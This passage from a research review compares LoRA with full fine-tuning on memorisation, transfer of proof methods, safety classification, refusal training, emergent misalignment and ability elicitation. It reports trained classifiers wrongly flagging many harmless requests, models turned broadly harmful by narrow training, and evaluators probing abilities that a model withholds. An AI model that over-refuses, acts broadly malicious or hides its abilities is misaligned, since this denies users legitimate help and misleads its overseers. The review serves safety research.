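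The 76% for full fine-tuning is not a limit on what the method can teach, either, because the model has billions of weights and the answers hold well under 100,000 bits. Zheng and colleagues tried only two learning rates for it, 0.00002 and 0.0002, and the model might have learned more at a rate between them. The effect of rank doesn't seem to come from QLoRA's compression of the frozen weights, because ordinary LoRA on a smaller Qwen3 model showed the same trend. Recall rose from 76% at rank 8 to 86% at rank 32, while the average score on the unrelated benchmarks fell from 57.0% to 40.2%.

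### Repeating the training text

A model can memorise the wording of its training text as well as the facts in it, which matters when the text is private. In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, Wang and Li (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers and ran a plagiarism detector on 1,000 texts sampled from each model. When each training example appeared 20 times, the detector found paraphrased copying in more than half of the samples from the fully fine-tuned model, but in almost none from the LoRA model.

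This comparison exaggerates the difference between the methods. Both used a learning rate of 0.0002, which is high for full fine-tuning, and the rank-16 adapters covered only the attention layers. Full fine-tuning also scored higher on the writing task, so LoRA may have copied less partly because it learned less.

*Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) found a similar effect in federated learning, where several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. LoRA reduced memorisation by up to a factor of ten with a negligible loss of accuracy. The reduction was larger for Llama 2 than for a Mistral model of the same size.

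LoRA may therefore lower the risk of leaks but doesn't remove it. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the rank-4 adapter kept 5.4 of the 6.6 bits in a two-digit secret that appeared only four times in the training set.

### Learning a method of proof

To test whether fine-tuning teaches a skill, researchers need problems that use the skill in a new setting. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* paired each of two topics, probability and combinatorics, with each of two solution methods. One method is to find a quantity that never changes. For example, if a game repeatedly replaces two numbers on a blackboard with their sum, the total of all the numbers on the board stays the same. The other method is to count the same collection in two ways and set the results equal.

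Suppose the test consists of probability problems solved by finding an unchanging quantity. One model trains on combinatorics problems solved the same way, and another on probability problems solved by double counting. The study's main measure is the first model's accuracy minus the second's. The study tests on each of the four combinations of topic and method, so a set of unusually good training problems can't skew the overall average.

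The average difference was similar for the two methods, 12.0 points with LoRA and 11.1 with full fine-tuning, but the change in accuracy from the untrained model is a more direct comparison. The table shows this change, in percentage points, for four models trained on 450 problems.

| Model | Same approach, LoRA | Same approach, full | Same topic, LoRA | Same topic, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +10.2 | +11.0 | −6.3 | −8.8 |
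| Llama-3-8B | +14.9 | +7.5 | +3.5 | +0.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | +17.7 | +19.8 | +7.3 | +7.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | +11.9 | +8.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |
| Average | +13.7 | +11.6 | +1.7 | +0.5 |

Both methods taught something that carried over to a new topic. LoRA did much better on Llama and somewhat better on Gemma, while full fine-tuning was slightly ahead on the other two models.

Full fine-tuning was run with only one seed, so it is hard to say how much of this is chance. In the main LoRA experiments, which used three seeds, the difference between the two kinds of training data varied by up to 2.6 points from seed to seed for the same model. The researchers also used a single learning rate for full fine-tuning, and a different optimiser on the larger models.

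The table leaves out Mistral-7B, on which full fine-tuning did not converge. In same-approach training, Mistral gained only 0.4 points with full fine-tuning, compared with 11.7 with LoRA. Leaving it out makes sense for measuring how much full fine-tuning can teach when training works. But a failure on one model in five matters to someone who wants a dependable recipe. A lower learning rate might have prevented the failure.

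### New skills and unused ones

These gains could come from a new skill or from better use of one the model already had. A change in answer format can't explain the advantage of same-approach training, because the same-topic problems had the same format and helped much less. The model must have picked up something about the solution method.

The models probably did not learn the method from scratch. Same-approach LoRA training on only 150 problems, for about 30 steps, raised accuracy by an average of 9.7 points across five models. Tripling the number of problems raised the gain only to 13.3 points. All the models had probably seen both methods in pretraining, and a few worked examples may have been enough to make them use the right one. The researchers warn that a low score before training does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge.

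If fine-tuning mainly brings out existing skills, an adapter needs to store very little, and LoRA should do about as well as full fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues' mathematics experiment fits this prediction. They trained Qwen3-4B on 94,000 worked solutions and tested it on six sets of problems. It averaged 42.5% with full fine-tuning, 42.6% with QLoRA at rank 16 and 42.0% with QLoRA at rank 32. All three caused little forgetting.

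However, Zheng and colleagues do not report the untrained model's mathematics scores, so the tie could also mean that none of the methods taught much. They set QLoRA's learning rate at half that of full fine-tuning, although LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning. *Collaboratively adding new knowledge to an LLM* (2024) compared the methods on a wider range of tasks. Full fine-tuning did better on science questions and meeting summaries, and LoRA did better on a Chinese-language task and Python code completion, but the average difference was small.

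One way to tell the two kinds of learning apart is to give the model many attempts at the problems before fine-tuning. If it sometimes solves them, training may only need to make it succeed more often. Another way is to limit how much information the adapter can hold. The smallest TinyLoRA adapter, for example, holds 208 bits, which is far too few to store the contents of an arithmetic course.

Neither test divides skills cleanly, because a skill can combine old parts in a new way. A model that knows Python and has read about graph theory may still have to learn an unfamiliar graph library. LoRA fell short most clearly in continued pretraining on billions of tokens, which contained far more new material than a few hundred worked solutions.

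### Telling safe requests from unsafe ones

In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) compared the methods on a change in behaviour, labelling a user's request as safe or unsafe. They trained two 400-million-parameter models on 29,095 labelled requests: an encoder, which reads the whole text at once, and a decoder, which reads from left to right. They set the learning rates in advance, with LoRA's ten times that of full fine-tuning, and ran most versions with 15 random seeds. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over safe and unsafe requests.

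| Model and output | Learning rates | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, label | preset | 82.6 | 84.6 |
| Decoder, label | preset | 78.0 | 80.8 |
| Decoder, written verdict | preset | 78.7 | 81.3 |
| Decoder, verdict and reason | preset | 82.7 | 82.6 |
| Encoder, label | tuned | 84.4 | 84.1 |

At the preset learning rates, full fine-tuning led by 2 to 3 points whenever the model gave only a label or verdict. Tuning the encoder's learning rates on separate validation data eliminated full fine-tuning's lead. The best rate for each method was a quarter of the preset one. Using the preset rate instead had lowered the validation score by 3.4 points for LoRA but only 0.2 for full fine-tuning.

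LoRA's preset learning rate may have been too high because Alderete and colleagues multiplied the adapter's output by 16, instead of by 2 as under the common rule that α is twice the rank. The best learning rate for LoRA was still ten times that for full fine-tuning, so copying the usual ratio was not enough to make the comparison fair.

Training the decoder to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict also closed the gap. The reason came too late to affect the verdict directly, but it gave the model more to learn from. A fixed sentence of the same length gave no benefit. Reasons taken from other requests with the same label gave 60% of the benefit, so part of the benefit depended on matching the reason to the request. Poor tuning may account for some of the gain, since halving LoRA's learning rate raised the verdict-only score by 1.7 points.

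Neither method reliably taught the models to recognise harmful requests. At the preset rates, the trained models wrongly flagged 27% to 66% of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. An 8-billion-parameter model given only instructions, with no training on the task, flagged 2% to 3%. With both methods, accuracy on requests like those in the training set was a poor predictor of behaviour on other kinds of requests.

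### Teaching a model to refuse

A model may need only a small change to learn to refuse harmful requests. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on harmful requests paired with refusals. The models had already learned to solve hard problems step by step, an ability that safety training often weakens.

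Full fine-tuning made the models much safer but reduced their scores in mathematics, science and programming. LoRA at rank 1 made them about as safe and kept most of their reasoning ability. Higher ranks did not improve the trade-off between safety and reasoning. On the 14-billion-parameter model, adapting only one of the three MLP matrices in each layer worked at least as well on most tests as adapting all three. On the same model, adapting only the middle third of the layers worked nearly as well as adapting all of them.

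The pair explain this with a simple linear model. Let k be the rank that the new task needs, r the rank of the adapter and d a measure of how many directions the old ability uses. Once r is at least k, the loss on the old task is at most roughly:

C · (r − k) / d

C is a constant that sets the scale of the loss. Using more rank than the new task needs damages an old ability, but the damage is smaller when that ability is spread over many directions. If refusal needs few directions and reasoning uses many, a low-rank adapter should be able to teach refusal without harming reasoning much.

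In practice, full fine-tuning would probably erase less of the old ability than the theory predicts. The theory assumes that the old and new tasks use separate directions and that training continues until the model solves the new task perfectly. Under these assumptions, full fine-tuning erases the old ability completely, even though the new data contain only faint noise in the directions that ability uses. Real safety training lasts only a few epochs. A lower learning rate might also help full fine-tuning preserve more reasoning ability, as it did for general abilities in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

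LoRA's advantage disappeared on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which had no special training in reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suggest this is because following simple instructions uses fewer directions than reasoning does. But the model was also much smaller and the tests were different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The safety tests included no attempts to trick the model. They also contained only harmful requests, so they couldn't show whether the model had begun to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, as the classifiers did.

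### Bad behaviour that spreads

A small adapter can also teach a model broadly harmful behavior. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, begins to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Turner and colleagues had produced this effect with a single rank-1 adapter. Rao, Gong and colleagues reproduced it by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, both with one rank-1 adapter and with rank-32 adapters throughout the model.

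The rank-1 adapter had few parameters but could still have a strong effect, because setting α to 256 multiplied its output by 256, compared with 2 for the rank-32 adapters. A low rank therefore does not guarantee that a change in behaviour will stay narrow.

The length of the answers in the training data also affected the result. At first, about 40 examples of safe financial advice seemed to undo the damage, and more risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

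Rao and colleagues did not test full fine-tuning, but *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compared the two methods by training Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code with each. The model became broadly misaligned with rank-32 LoRA but not with full fine-tuning.

The paper also compares each change inside the model with a direction associated with misaligned behaviour. A positive cosine similarity means that training moved the model towards that direction, and a negative one means it moved the model away. The value was 0.17 for rank-1 LoRA and −0.10 for full fine-tuning. A second way of measuring the direction gave negative values for all versions of the instruction-tuned model, though the value for full fine-tuning was still the lowest. The evidence that the methods differ is therefore stronger than the evidence that they push the model in opposite directions.

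In this case, LoRA disturbed the model's general behaviour more than full fine-tuning did. LoRA's suggested bias towards familiar features might explain this, because a generally malicious character is a more familiar pattern than a particular set of coding flaws. That explanation is speculative, and one model trained on one kind of data can't show how often the difference occurs.

### Fine-tuning as a test of ability

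Safety evaluators sometimes fine-tune a model to find out whether it has a dangerous ability that it doesn't normally show. The developers may have trained it to refuse, or the model may be able to use a method but rarely do so. If the model still fails after fine-tuning, the evaluators may conclude that it lacks the ability.

A failed LoRA run is weak evidence that the model is at fault, because an evaluator who tried only one setting could easily have picked a bad one. In the validation tests by Alderete and colleagues, the same adapter on the same data scored 86.9% at its best learning rate and 68.0% at a rate 20 times higher. In Kazakov and Javat's reinforcement learning runs, high-rank adapters failed on problems that low-rank ones learned to solve.

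Switching to full fine-tuning does not solve the problem. It taught Mistral almost nothing in the mathematical transfer study, and it taught Qwen3 fewer facts than a rank-16 adapter did. A thorough test would try several learning rates, values of α and ranks, then add full fine-tuning if memory allows. LoRA needs less memory, which makes a wide search more practical.

The kind of training also matters. Reinforcement learning can fail to bring out an ability that the model almost never shows. Supervised training on correct examples can still bring it out, but it may teach the model the answers instead of revealing what it already knew. The test problems therefore have to differ from the training problems in more than wording.

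Success with a small adapter is easier to interpret, because the adapter has less room to store anything new. If an adapter that stores only a few hundred bits produces a complex skill, most of that skill must already have been in the model. Failure with such an adapter is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the skill, because a larger adapter might have worked. To rule out an ability, evaluators need to use the strongest training they can.

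Sometimes a model fails a question only because it declines to answer. Pletenev and colleagues looked at questions that their model never got right before training and always got right afterwards. In most runs, the original model had declined to answer 10% to 21% of them. Training on other facts may have brought out some knowledge the model already had, though the model could also have started to guess.

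Fine-tuning can also destroy the ability that evaluators are trying to measure. When the rank-64 adapter learned map facts, the model lost most of its programming ability, so a programming test after that training would have badly underestimated what the original model could do. Evaluators can guard against this by testing at several points during training and checking that unrelated abilities remain.

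Researchers can also test the whole procedure on a model deliberately trained to withhold a known ability. If fine-tuning doesn't bring that ability back, its failure on another model is only weak evidence that the other model lacks the ability. If it does, a later failure is stronger evidence, though another model's ability may be harder to bring out.
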